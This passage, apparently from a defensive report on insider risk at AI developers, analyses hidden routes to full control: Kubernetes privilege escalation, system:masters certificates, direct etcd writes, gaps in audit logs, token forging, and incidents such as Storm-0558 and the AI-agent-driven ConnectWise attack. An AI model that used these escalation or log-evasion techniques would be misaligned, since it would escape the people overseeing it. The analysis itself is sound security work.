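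*Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (AWS, 2025) says that the limit took effect in July 2025 and is enough for 800,000 Nvidia GPUs in a single cluster. AWS advises most customers to split large systems into independent parts. But *Under the hood*, by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, argues that splitting AI training leaves expensive chips idle and complicates scheduling and repairs, and that some training software is designed to have the whole cluster visible to it. However, a larger cluster puts more of a company's work within reach of each of its administrators. In 2021 OpenAI had several clusters that could not communicate with one another. It separated them to contain failures, but this would also have helped to contain a rogue administrator.

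### Roles and bindings

Ordinary requests to a cluster go to its API server, which identifies the requester and then checks the requester's roles. This check is called role-based access control, or RBAC. A role lists permitted actions, such as creating pods or reading their logs. A binding gives the role to a person, a group or a service account, which is an identity for a program.

Clusters have subdivisions called namespaces, often one for each team. If a company binds the cluster-admin role to an engineer in one namespace, she has full control there and no power elsewhere. If it binds the role across the whole cluster, she can take any action on anything in the cluster.

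According to the Kubernetes project, roles can only add permissions, because RBAC has no "deny" rules. A company therefore can't use RBAC to limit a cluster-admin the way an SCP limits an administrator in an AWS member account. The nearest equivalent is admission control, a check that can reject or change a request after RBAC has allowed it. OpenAI's 2021 clusters used one such check to direct each team's new jobs to machines that the team was entitled to use. But the settings for these checks are objects in the cluster, so a cluster-admin can remove them.

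Kubernetes normally stops users from granting permissions they lack, but two rights override this rule. The escalate right lets someone who can edit roles add any permission to them. The bind right lets someone who can create bindings assign a role without having its permissions. Both have sensible uses. In an example from Kubernetes, a user may assign three standard roles within a single namespace, which would spare a team from asking a central administrator each time somebody joins. A broad grant is much more dangerous, because someone who can bind any role across the cluster can assign themselves cluster-admin and is therefore effectively a super-administrator. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* also warns about the right to impersonate other users, so a company should include the holders of all three rights when it counts its cluster-admins.

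The cluster-admin role is hard to abolish by editing it, because each time the API server starts, it restores any permissions missing from the default roles and any members missing from the default bindings. An administrator can turn off this repair, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may stop working without its default permissions and members.

### The system:masters group

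One of the default bindings gives cluster-admin to the system:masters group, but the group's power does not depend on that binding, because the API server accepts any request from a member without checking roles. Tenable's *4.1.6 Avoid use of system:masters group* explains that this exemption is part of the API server's source code. *Kubernetes authorization*, by the security vendor Aqua Security, demonstrates that a member who deleted every RBAC object that could have granted full rights still had them.

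A company can also connect its own authorization service to a cluster, such as one that refuses risky actions until a colleague approves them. This service would not restrain members of the system:masters group either, because the API server never sends it their requests, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

Kubernetes' *PKI certificates and requirements* calls system:masters a "break-glass, super user group". Its purpose is probably emergency repair, like that of the AWS root user. Kubeadm, the project's own installation tool, creates two administrator files to keep this power separate from daily work. The everyday file names an ordinary group that gets the cluster-admin role through a binding. A company can cancel that access by deleting the binding, but this cuts off everyone in the group. The other file names system:masters, and kubeadm creates it only on the machine where the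 installation began. Some other tools put system:masters in the everyday file.

Both files contain client certificates. A certificate lists its holder's name and groups, and the API server accepts it if the cluster's certificate authority has signed it. According to Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide*, certificates suit machines better than people because nobody can revoke one or change its groups before it expires, and the cluster keeps no permanent record of the certificates it has issued. The certificate's private key also can't have a password, so anyone who copies the file can use it.

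*You Can't Revoke a Kubeconfig* (2026), a blog post, describes an engineer whose colleague left with administrator access to production clusters. Such access can last long after someone leaves. Sample output in Kubernetes' *Certificate Management with kubeadm* shows an administrator certificate with 364 days left. If the certificate gets its power from a binding, an administrator can remove the access by deleting the binding. But if it names system:masters, the company has to replace the certificate authority's key, which may disrupt the whole cluster.

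A person with a certificate never signs in through the identity provider, so disabling a leaver's company account or requiring a physical key at sign-in has no effect on the certificate. Kubernetes recommends that staff sign in through an outside identity source with short-lived tokens. But a company can't turn off certificates completely, because the cluster's own components use them to identify themselves to one another, as Tenable's *2.1.1 Client certificate authentication should not be used for users* points out. So a certificate that somebody issued in secret would still work, even if company policy forbids certificates for staff.

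### Other ways to control a cluster

The API server keeps the cluster's roles, bindings, jobs and stored passwords in a database called etcd. Someone who can write to etcd directly can change the access rules without going through the API server's checks or appearing in the cluster's audit log. According to the Kubernetes project, etcd has no widely accepted permission system of its own. It gives full access to anyone with a certificate from an authority it trusts, typically including certificates meant only for checking that the database is working. The project therefore advises operators to reserve a certificate authority for etcd alone and to restrict which machines can connect to it.

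The private key of the cluster's main certificate authority is just as powerful. Its holder can sign a certificate for any name and any group, including system:masters. According to KubeDojo's training guide *Module 2.4*, kubeadm makes the authority valid for ten years by default, so someone who copied the key could keep this power long after leaving the company. Another key signs service account tokens, and its holder could pose as any program in the cluster that uses them.

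Kubeadm normally stores these keys on the machines that run the control plane, so anyone with full access to one of those machines can usually take over the cluster, even if they have no role in Kubernetes. A company can keep the authority's private key elsewhere and copy only finished certificates to the cluster. An intruder on the control plane then couldn't steal the key and use it later. But the company would have to create and renew the certificates itself, and the intruder could still reach the database.

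A cluster-admin can often get into the control-plane machines too. The Kubernetes project warns that users who can run privileged pods, which have few restrictions, may be able to take control of the node those pods run on. If the API server and etcd run on nodes that accept such pods, a cluster-admin can reach their files. OpenAI's 2021 design made this harder by running both on dedicated machines, with the API servers outside the cluster. Its largest clusters had five machines for the API servers and five for etcd. The separation could have kept a cluster-admin away from the database and the keys, but the people who managed those ten machines could still have given themselves cluster-admin.

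Kubernetes has no user database of its own and takes people's names and groups from whatever sign-in system the company has connected. If a binding gives cluster-admin to a group called "platform team" in the company's directory, anyone who can add members to that group can also make someone a cluster-admin.

If the company rents its machines, the cloud administrator has more power than any of these people. That administrator can usually replace the cluster's control-plane machines or gain access to their disks. Roles inside the cluster do not limit what someone does through the cloud's own control plane.

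### The audit log

The API server can record each request it receives, including who made it, when, from where and on which object. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes four levels of detail: no record, the basic facts of the request, those facts plus the content of the request, and those facts plus the content of both the request and the response.

A policy file sets the logging level for each request, and without one the API server logs nothing. The server applies the first rule that matches a request. An early rule that excludes one account therefore overrides a later rule that records everybody, so a reviewer has to read the rules in order. Some exclusions are legitimate, because routine traffic between components would otherwise fill the log.

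In a self-run cluster, anyone who can edit the API server's settings or files on the control-plane machines can change the audit policy and turn off audit logging. The cluster-admin role alone doesn't grant this power, because the policy is a file on a machine and not an object in the cluster, but a cluster-admin who can get into the machine can change it. The server can write audit records to a local file, which the same people can delete, or send them to another system.

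Sending the records elsewhere protects them better but can lose some. By default, the server collects records in memory and sends them in batches, and if more than 10,000 are waiting, it drops the excess. In a stricter mode, the server refuses any request it can't log on arrival. An AI developer might reasonably hesitate to use that mode, because a logging failure could stop new jobs from starting and failed ones from restarting. In OpenAI's 2021 clusters, the biggest jobs stopped and had to restart from a saved copy whenever a single pod failed.

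Even a complete cluster log omits direct access to etcd and direct commands to the agent that runs pods on each node. According to Kubernetes, one permission that administrators might mistake for read-only allows such commands on every pod on a node. The log also doesn't cover what a program does once it is running. In OpenAI's 2021 clusters, the pods within a large training job communicated directly with one another, and most jobs read data from cloud storage or saved their progress there. A cluster log would record who had started such a job but not which model weights it had read. An investigator would need the storage service's own logs to find that out.

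### Managed clusters

In a managed cluster, the cloud provider runs the control-plane machines. The customer's staff still assign roles and run jobs, but normally can't open the files on those machines. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 2*, the provider also typically does not expose all of the machines' services to remote connections.

| Source of power | Self-run cluster | Managed cluster |
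|---|---|---|
| Roles and bindings | The company's cluster-admins | The company's cluster-admins |
| Cluster database | Whoever manages its machines or holds a certificate it accepts | The provider |
| Certificate authority's key | Whoever can read it on the control plane, or wherever the company keeps it | Normally the provider |
| system:masters certificates | Whoever controls the certificate authority | Depends on the service; Google's rejects requests for them |
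| Audit policy | Whoever controls the API server's files | The provider, on Google's service |
| Stopping the audit log | The same people | The provider; on Google's service, the customer can also limit some records |
| Replacing the cluster | Whoever manages the machines, and any cloud administrator above them | The customer's cloud administrators |

On Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, Google supplies the API server's policy file, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. But the customer chooses which "Data Access" records to keep, and these include records of listing pods and reading their logs. Someone at the customer who controls those settings could therefore hide part of what an intruder had looked at, without being able to edit the policy file.

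A managed service protects an AI developer well against its own engineers in some respects, because a dishonest cluster-admin can't rewrite the database directly or copy the certificate authority's key from a control-plane machine. But the developer has to trust the provider. AWS runs this database, etcd, for its EKS customers, and according to Jeedigunta and colleagues, its largest clusters now use an internal AWS system to keep the database's copies consistent. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS for a part of its clusters that OpenAI ran itself in 2021.

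The customer's cloud administrators remain powerful. They create an EKS cluster by sending a request to AWS, as Kazuya describes, so AWS permissions determine who can create one. On GKE, staff sign in to the cluster through Google Cloud, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *Ensure authentication using Client Certificates is Disabled*, so the people who manage the company's Google Cloud accounts are powerful too. An executive who wanted to run a secret training job could not order anyone at the company to edit a managed cluster's database, but could tell a cloud administrator to create a second cluster, give it access to the same model weights and leave the security team off its list of users.

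## How lesser permissions add up to full control

At the company that Storm-0501 attacked, the people who could reset one particular password in the office directory were effectively super-administrators, though they were not on its list of Global Administrators. To find such people, a company has to trace chains of permissions as well as read job titles.

Auditors usually check who has access to what and whether they need it. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) argues that this misses how an attacker can use one permission to gain the next. SpecterOps sells software for finding such chains. One case in the report involves ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual machines on one physical server. When a company connected ESXi to its directory, the software gave full control of the server to any directory group named "ESX Admins". An access review would often have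 found only a few IT staff in that group. But in several companies, SpecterOps found chains of badly set permissions through which thousands of users could have gained control of the group. These servers often ran the directory, so control of them could lead to control of every account. VMware has fixed the problem in version 8.

### Working backwards from the top

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) represents such chains as a graph. Its nodes are machines, accounts and groups, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first can control the second. An administrator's account has an arrow to each machine it administers. A machine has an arrow to the account of anyone signed in to it, because it holds a credential that lets it act for them. An attacker who takes over the first node in a path of arrows can also take over the last.

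To find its effective super-administrators, a company can search this graph backwards:

1. Start a set that contains only the top roles.
2. Add every node that has an arrow to something already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In symbols, if S₀ is the set of top roles, each round produces

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x : x → y for some y in Sₖ}

where x → y means that x can take control of y, and ∪ joins two sets. Every round either adds a node or ends the search, so the search always finishes.

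### An example with ten nodes

A hypothetical AI developer has two Global Administrators, Priya and Tom. Its deployment pipeline, a program that applies approved changes to the company's systems, also updates permissions, including who holds the Global Administrator role. Its five help desk staff can reset the password and second authentication factor of anyone except a Global Administrator.

| Node | Main arrows | Source of control | Round added |
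|---|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator role | None needed | It is the top role | Start |
| Priya | The role | She holds it | 1 |
| Tom | The role | He holds it | 1 |
| Deployment pipeline | The role | It can change who holds the role | 1 |
| Maya, a release engineer | The pipeline | She can change the code it runs | 2 |
| Backup application | The pipeline | It can replace the contents of the pipeline's server | 2 |
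| Device-management administrator | Priya and Tom | He can install software on their laptops | 2 |
| Backup operator | The backup application | She controls what it restores | 3 |
| Help desk | Maya, the device-management administrator, the backup operator and the researcher | It can reset their sign-in details | 3 |
| Researcher | None | She can read model weights and start jobs | Never |

The company officially lists two Global Administrators, but the search finds ten people and two programs that hold the role or can obtain it. The researcher, who works with the weights every day, is the only person in the example who cannot obtain it. The help desk can still do so through Maya and the pipeline, although whoever barred it from resetting Priya's and Tom's passwords probably thought that was enough.

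Two changes would together bring the count back to two. If the pipeline loses its power over the Global Administrator role, Maya, the backup operator and both programs drop out of the count, which leaves eight people. The help desk is still among them because it can take over the device-management administrator's account. If Priya and Tom also do their administrative work on separate machines that the device-management system cannot reach, only they remain. They would have to update the role by hand, without whatever review the pipeline provided, and maintain the separate machines themselves.

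An arrow means one node can take control of another without help. If the pipeline needed approval from both Maya and a second engineer, neither would have an arrow to it. But the help desk could reset both engineers' sign-in details and supply both approvals itself. A company therefore has to check both whether any approver can act alone and whether any one node controls enough approvers.

Graph tools build their arrows mostly from technical permissions, so they would not normally include an arrow from a chief executive to the administrators who report to her. If Tom would carry out any order she gave, the company should add an arrow from her to him. She would then count as an effective super-administrator, even if she had no administrative account.

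### Tier 0

Microsoft's tier model was an early attempt to stop such chains from reaching the most powerful accounts. Microsoft designed it for Active Directory, its directory for office networks, and put the most critical accounts and systems in tier 0. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* advises companies to stop tier 0 administrators from signing in to less secure machines, so that control of those machines no longer leads directly to control of the administrators' accounts.

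Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* now equates tier 0 with the whole control plane, including identity systems and the network controls that enforce access. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* adds that nobody should be able to control a higher layer from a lower one, whether by an attack or by abusing a legitimate process.

On the graph, this means no arrow should enter tier 0 from outside. The developer in the example must either remove the pipeline's arrow to the Global Administrator role or protect the pipeline, its backup application and everyone who controls them as carefully as it protects Priya and Tom. Microsoft lists AI agents among the users of a company's systems, so an agent that can change the pipeline's code also belongs in tier 0 if Maya does.

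Companies find it hard to keep the tiers separate. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) attributes this to configuration errors and to administrators who sign in where they shouldn't. It cites a 2025 report by Atkinson in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to tier 0. Those networks may not be typical, but the figure suggests that a company should check that its tiers are intact.

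### Measurements and tools

The most detailed measurement comes from Dunagan and colleagues, who studied one large organization for eight and a half days in March 2007. Its graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 security groups and about 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had signed in. From 981 of them, an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 other machines.

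This calculation assumed that people would keep signing in to the same machines. Another calculation assumed, in the defenders' favour, that machines discarded each user's credential straight after sign-in. Even then, an attacker starting from the median machine in a sample of 100 could have reached over 700 others within a day.

Their software, Heat-ray, proposed removing small sets of arrows to split the graph into separate pieces. The researchers accepted or rejected the proposals under guidelines based on their work with the organization's administrators, and the software adjusted its later proposals in response. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, the number of machines from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. Simpler rules, which targeted both large groups with administrative rights and powerful accounts that signed in to many machines,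 left more than 240 such machines.

These results were calculated on a graph and assume that the organization could make every accepted change. They also count machines, not routes to a top role, so they don't show how many effective super-administrators the organization had. They still suggest that a company can remove most of its dangerous paths with a manageable number of changes. Similar studies are rare, probably because, as Dunagan and colleagues note, the data would also show attackers which paths to use.

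*Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023), a report by the security vendor XM Cyber, also found that a few weaknesses matter far more than the rest. Only 2% of those it identified were at points where paths to critical assets converge. It reported that 71% of firms had weaknesses that could let an attacker move from their office network into their cloud.

SpecterOps's tool BloodHound automates the search for paths. It covered only Active Directory when it came out in 2016, but SpecterOps has since added Entra ID, Azure and paths that cross between the office network and the cloud. A tool can find a path only if it covers every arrow along that path, so the 2016 version could have missed the whole cloud half of the Storm-0501 attack.

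This kind of analysis seems to be less widely adopted than Ngo suggests in calling it standard practice. In a survey for SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026), 54% of respondents said they used automated tools to find these paths, and 35% said they had fully implemented such a product, up from 21% in 2025. SpecterOps sells such a product, so its survey is more likely to overstate adoption than to understate it.

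### What a search can prove

A search of the graph covers only the accounts and permissions that exist when the company draws it. But people keep creating accounts and changing roles, and some permissions, such as the escalate right in Kubernetes, are powerful because of the changes they allow. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether any general procedure could account for all such future changes.

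They modelled a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. People change the table through commands, which check that certain rights are present and then carry out a fixed list of steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. One command might let the owner of a file share it:

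if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file)

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell that lacks it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every system and every starting table.

They proved this by showing that a table and its commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects represents the machine's memory, and the rights represent the memory's contents and the machine's current state. Each command carries out one step of the computation. They arranged the commands so that a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no procedure can answer the safety question for every system of permissions.

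*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), drawing on a textbook by Matt Bishop, calls the construction deliberately artificial and the result primarily theoretical. No company sets up its permissions to imitate a computer, but the proof needs only commands that check, add and delete rights and create subjects, and administrators routinely do all of these things.

The question can be answered for systems that are simple enough. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for systems in which every command has a single step, though they admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. A procedure also exists for systems in which nobody can create new subjects or objects, but it may be far too slow for a large system. Every real computer can hold only a limited number of objects, so the question is answerable in principle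 but not necessarily in practice. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, however, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 that a procedure can check in time proportional to its size.

An AI developer therefore can't expect a tool to certify every possible arrangement of permissions. A tool can prove that someone is an effective super-administrator by finding one chain of commands that gives them full control. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes programs that search for such chains. A thorough search will eventually find a chain if one exists, but if there is none, the search may never end.

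The developer could instead draw a cautious graph, with an arrow for every step that might give somebody control, including steps through accounts and roles that do not exist yet. This would produce some false alarms, but if the graph had no path to full control from outside a trusted group, the developer could rely on that result. The result would hold only if the graph included every real step, and an undocumented feature of a cloud service could create one that it missed.

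The 1976 result does not prove that every system must have a super-administrator. Harrison and colleagues stressed that people may still be able to prove a particular system safe. If nobody holds a certain right at the start and no command can add it, nobody will ever hold it, and an engineer can check this by reading the commands. The engineer would also have to check that nobody can write new commands or replace the system that enforces them.

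When testing whether a right could leak, Harrison and colleagues advised leaving out the people whom the owner trusts not to pass it on. Otherwise, any owner who can share a file makes the system look unsafe. They also left the superuser out of their model of UNIX. These exclusions make sense if a company wants to know whether an ordinary employee could gain full control. To prove that nobody can, it has to include trusted people such as Priya and Tom, and the proof will fail as long as either of them can run a command that grants full control.

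## Acting under another identity

Someone on the hypothetical developer's help desk could reset the password of Maya, the release engineer, sign in as her and change the pipeline's code. The log would correctly show that Maya's account made the change, because it records the identity that the system accepted. But an investigator who assumed that Maya made the change herself would blame the wrong person. Several features of identity systems also let a person or program use someone else's identity without using or changing that user's password.

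### Permitted impersonation in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets an administrator act as another user, which is useful for checking what a colleague's permissions allow. Some companies also put a gateway in front of their clusters that signs staff in and passes on each request in the user's name. Cluster-admins have the impersonate right automatically, and they can let others impersonate any user or only named ones.

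The Kubernetes API server identifies the requester by their own credential and checks that they may impersonate the user they named. It then ignores the requester's permissions and treats the request as if the named user had sent it. Anyone who may impersonate any user and any group can claim membership of the system:masters group, which has unrestricted access to the cluster.

The audit log records the identity that signed in and the identity it assumed in separate fields. When a gateway acts for users, those fields hold the gateway's name and the user's. Only the gateway's own records show whether the user made the request, and anyone who controls the gateway can act as any user it serves.

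### Google's domain-wide delegation

Google's domain-wide delegation similarly lets an application act as any user in a company's Google domain. Companies use it to make backups, move mail between systems and search staff accounts in legal cases, where asking thousands of employees for consent would be impractical.

A super admin sets up domain-wide delegation by entering the application's identifier in Google's admin console, along with the kinds of data the application may use, such as mail or calendars. When the application needs a user's data, it sends Google a request that names the user and is signed with the application's own key. Google checks the signature and the super admin's approval, but not the user's password or security key. A company can limit which kinds of data the application uses but not which users it acts as, so it can also act as a super admin. If its approval covers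 managing the directory, it can use that identity to appoint another administrator.

Anyone who can create a key for the application gains the same power. That person may be an engineer who manages the Google Cloud project where the application runs but has no role in the directory.

Google's records of mail and file activity generally name the user, while a separate record of token use names the application. An investigator usually has to compare the two records to learn that software opened a file, and neither shows who was operating the software. Google recommends avoiding this kind of delegation wherever an application can work under its own identity.

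### Minting tokens

An identity provider signs each token with a private key, and the systems that rely on the provider hold the matching public key. A system typically accepts a token if the signature matches, the token is meant for that system and it has not expired. A valid signature proves only that somebody used the private key, and the system normally doesn't check with the identity provider that the user signed in. Anyone who copies the key can therefore create and sign a token for any user, which engineers call minting or forging a token.

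An administrator can do the same without stealing a key, by configuring the system to trust a second identity source whose key they control. Storm-0501 did this with a stolen Global Administrator account.

In both cases the receiving system logs the name of the impersonated user. It may also log a second authentication factor that nobody used, because a token can include a statement that the user completed one. Adding an identity source leaves an entry in the directory's audit log, but copying a key may leave no record. The best evidence is often a sign-in that the receiving system recorded but the identity provider did not.

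At an AI developer, someone with this power could open the model weights as the researcher who normally works with them, and the storage log would record the access under her name. To show that she was not responsible, the company would need the identity provider's sign-in records, kept where the impersonator could not edit them.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management product from the US company SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers received the updates, but the hackers went further into far fewer networks, including those of nine federal agencies.

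In 2020, many large organizations ran their own identity provider on a server in the office network and had configured Microsoft's cloud to trust it. The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) explains that hackers who controlled such a server could steal its signing key and forge login assertions for any user, including administrators. The cloud accepted these assertions because their signatures were valid. If the hackers could not get the key, they tried to gain enough privileges in the cloud tenant to add a trusted certificate of their own. They also added new credentials to applications that already had access to data.

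Resetting passwords did not stop the forgeries, because the hackers were not using passwords. The organization had to replace the signing key. Investigators could look for cloud sign-ins with no matching record on the organization's own server, but an intruder who controlled that server might have deleted or altered its records.

### Storm-0558

The SolarWinds hackers needed a separate key for each organization, but Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft linked to China, needed only one because that key belonged to Microsoft.

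Naked Security's *Microsoft hit by Storm season* (2023) reports that the group accessed email at about 25 organizations, including government agencies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, later counted 22 affected organizations and more than 500 affected people in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The key should not have given access to the mail of governments and companies, but the mail service failed to check that it was valid for their accounts. Naked Security points out that Microsoft could correct its failings without asking customers to install anything. For the same reason, customers could not have corrected them themselves.

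The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed mail log and had written its own alert for unusual access. Microsoft's investigators first assumed that malware had copied genuine tokens from users' devices, but later established that the group was forging tokens with the consumer key. According to the Board, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

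### Actor tokens in Entra ID

*One Token to rule them all* (2025), by the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes a flaw disclosed in September 2025 that would have let an attacker impersonate users without any signing key. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with one another. These tokens were genuine and signed, but a service holding one could wrap it in an unsigned statement naming the user the service was acting for.

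An older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Someone with an actor token from their own test tenant could have acted as a user in almost any other company's tenant, including a Global Administrator. The tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them in that time, and the sign-in rules that companies set in Conditional Access did not apply to them.

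The victim would have had little evidence to investigate. Entra ID did not log the issuing of actor tokens, and the old interface did not log reads of data. Changes appeared in the audit log, but under the impersonated administrator's name, next to the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. An auditor who did not know about actor tokens could easily have taken this for routine activity.

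Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed the check within three days. In August, Microsoft stopped applications from requesting actor tokens for the old interface. It listed the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 and found no sign of misuse in its internal records. Customers had to rely on that finding because their own logs would not have recorded an attacker reading their data.

### ConnectWise

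In October 2026 attackers used application identities stolen from ConnectWise to enter the Microsoft 365 tenants of many companies at once. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run IT for smaller companies. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that an administrator at each client approves ConnectWise's backup application in Entra ID, and the application can then read and write data without anyone signing in. A single credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application.

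Earlier reports described this kind of attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) that intruders might have obtained another backup vendor's application secrets and used them to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Microsoft (2025) had described a group called Silk Typhoon using keys stolen from cloud companies to reach those companies' customers.

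Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents carry out security tests. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations.

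The AI agents succeeded because of stolen credentials, not speed. According to Microsoft figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, more than 151,000 password guesses against 327 accounts all failed, but with four stolen application credentials the agents signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. They did not need a second authentication factor because there is no user or device to check when an application signs in, as Justin Kohler of SpecterOps explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* adds that Microsoft's Conditional Access policies for software identities do not cover applications that an outside vendor runs for many tenants, though customers have other controls.

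Microsoft counted more than 2,250 tenants where the attackers tried to sign in. Huntress, a company that monitors businesses for intrusions, confirmed unauthorized access to 162 tenants and later found successful sign-ins from the attackers' address in more than 300. Microsoft cautioned that even a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the attackers had read or taken data.

The sign-in logs recorded the correct application but not who was operating it. According to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*, the attackers' network address gave them away. The application normally connected from inside Microsoft's cloud, but these sign-ins came from a hosting provider. An attacker who had rented machines in the same cloud might have been much harder to spot.

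Huntress also had to decide whether some hostile-looking activity was part of the attack. In roughly 50 organizations, other ConnectWise applications had given themselves administrator roles, mostly for controlling email. Help Net Security reports that this was probably ConnectWise's own automation, because the software signature matched that of the company's applications, but ConnectWise had not confirmed it.

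There was less doubt in one tenant, where a ConnectWise application gave itself the Global Administrator role and within about five minutes added credentials to two other trusted applications, including Huntress's security product. Those credentials would have worked until 2028. Anyone using the one added to Huntress's product would have appeared in the log as Huntress, the company hired to watch for intruders.

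The application could promote itself only because it already had permission to assign roles. In a separate attack described by Microsoft (2026), a group called Storm-2949 tried to add credentials to an application identity but failed because it lacked the permissions. Limiting what each application can do therefore helps even when its credential is stolen, although a backup service still needs to read most of what it protects.

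ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) shows how hard the damage was to undo. On October 17 the company disabled seven application identities. This stopped new sign-ins, but tokens already issued could still work until they expired, and any credentials the attackers had added to other applications remained. ConnectWise could not tell which tenants the attackers had affected, because it could not see activity inside them through its backup service. Each customer had to search its own logs, and the company warned that finding nothing could not rule out activity the logs had missed.

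In October it was still unclear how the attackers had obtained the credentials, according to Tom's Hardware. ConnectWise marked its investigation complete on November 18, but wrote the next day that restoring the service did not end the investigation.

### What the remedies would change

A hardware security module signs with a private key without releasing it. By September 2024, Microsoft reported that it was keeping the signing keys for consumer accounts and Entra ID in such modules. If Storm-0558 obtained a copy of the key, as seems likely, a module would have prevented the theft. It would have helped less against the SolarWinds hackers, who could have used the module to sign forged assertions for as long as they controlled the server, but could not have taken the key away to use later. A module does not stop an administrator from adding a trusted source with a key of their own, and it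 would not have prevented exploitation of the actor-token flaw, which required no stolen key.

ConnectWise chose a related remedy for its new backup application. The application gets short-lived tokens from Entra ID through a trust relationship set up in advance, so it no longer stores a secret for that connection that a thief could copy and use for months. But an intruder who controlled the system that Entra ID trusts could still request tokens, with whatever permissions the customers had approved. ConnectWise also has other secrets to protect, and in late November it had to replace a separate set of customer keys as a precaution after Microsoft disclosed a flaw in an Azure service that might have exposed them.

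Binding tokens to devices makes stolen tokens harder to use. An ordinary token works for whoever presents it. The Hacker News (2026) reports a campaign that compromised 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organizations by replaying tokens. A bound token contains a fingerprint of a key held in the user's device, and the receiving system makes the device prove that it has the key. A copied token is therefore useless on another machine, although malware on the user's own device can still use the original. Binding offers little protection against minting, because someone who holds the signing key can create a token with the fingerprint of a key in their own device.

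Neither remedy helps an investigator tell two people apart when one is legitimately acting for the other, which requires both names in the token and the log. RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, provides separate fields for the subject, whose identity the request carries, and the actor, who is using it. An AI agent that works with an engineer's own token leaves only the engineer's name in the log, whereas a token with both fields would show that the agent acted for her. AWS has a comparable feature called source identity, which stays attached to a person as they move from one role to another. A company can require it before anyone takes on a shared role.

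These fields are reliable only if whoever fills them in is honest. They would help a great deal against a dishonest engineer who uses a sanctioned impersonation feature, because the system itself adds the engineer's name. But someone who can mint tokens can enter any actor they like, so the fields would not expose that person.

To detect forged tokens, a company has to compare its identity provider's records of issued tokens with its other systems' records of accepted tokens. If every token has a unique number, a program can do this continuously and raise an alarm when an accepted token's number is missing from the issuing records. This would not have worked for the actor-token flaw, because Entra ID kept no record of issuing those tokens. It should work in other cases, as long as the people who run the identity provider cannot also edit its records or switch off the alarm.

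## Account recovery, email and domain names as routes to control

A forged token lets somebody act as an administrator until it expires, but account recovery can give them the administrator's account. Every provider needs a way to let customers back in when people lose passwords and security keys or leave a company without handing them over. Since the customer no longer has those credentials, the provider accepts other evidence, such as access to an email inbox. Anyone who can produce that evidence for a top administrator's account is in effect a super-administrator.

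Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* describes an account recovery in which access to an email inbox mattered more than knowing the password. Ruby Central is a nonprofit that runs RubyGems.org, which distributes software written in the Ruby language. On September 18, 2025, it told André Arko, a former maintainer, that it was removing his access to its live systems, but it did not change the AWS root password, which he had also had access to. The next day somebody changed that password and cut the permissions of Ruby Central's other users. Ruby Central learned of this on September 30, after Arko emailed to say that he still had access. About an hour after his email, its staff had regained control through AWS's reset procedure.

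Ruby Central attributes the password change to an unnamed "unauthorized actor". Arko (2025) wrote that he had root access throughout and reported it immediately. He also wrote that Ruby Central had never removed him from the shared password store, which Ruby Central disputes. Whoever changed the password apparently did not change the root user's email address. If they had, Ruby Central would probably have had to use documents to prove its claim to the account to AWS.

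### From the root user to the registrar

AWS sends a root password reset to the email address registered with the account. AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user* tells customers who have lost that address that they can restore it if they own its domain. They can also set up a mailbox that collects everything sent to nonexistent addresses at that domain. Anyone who takes control of the domain can therefore receive the reset.

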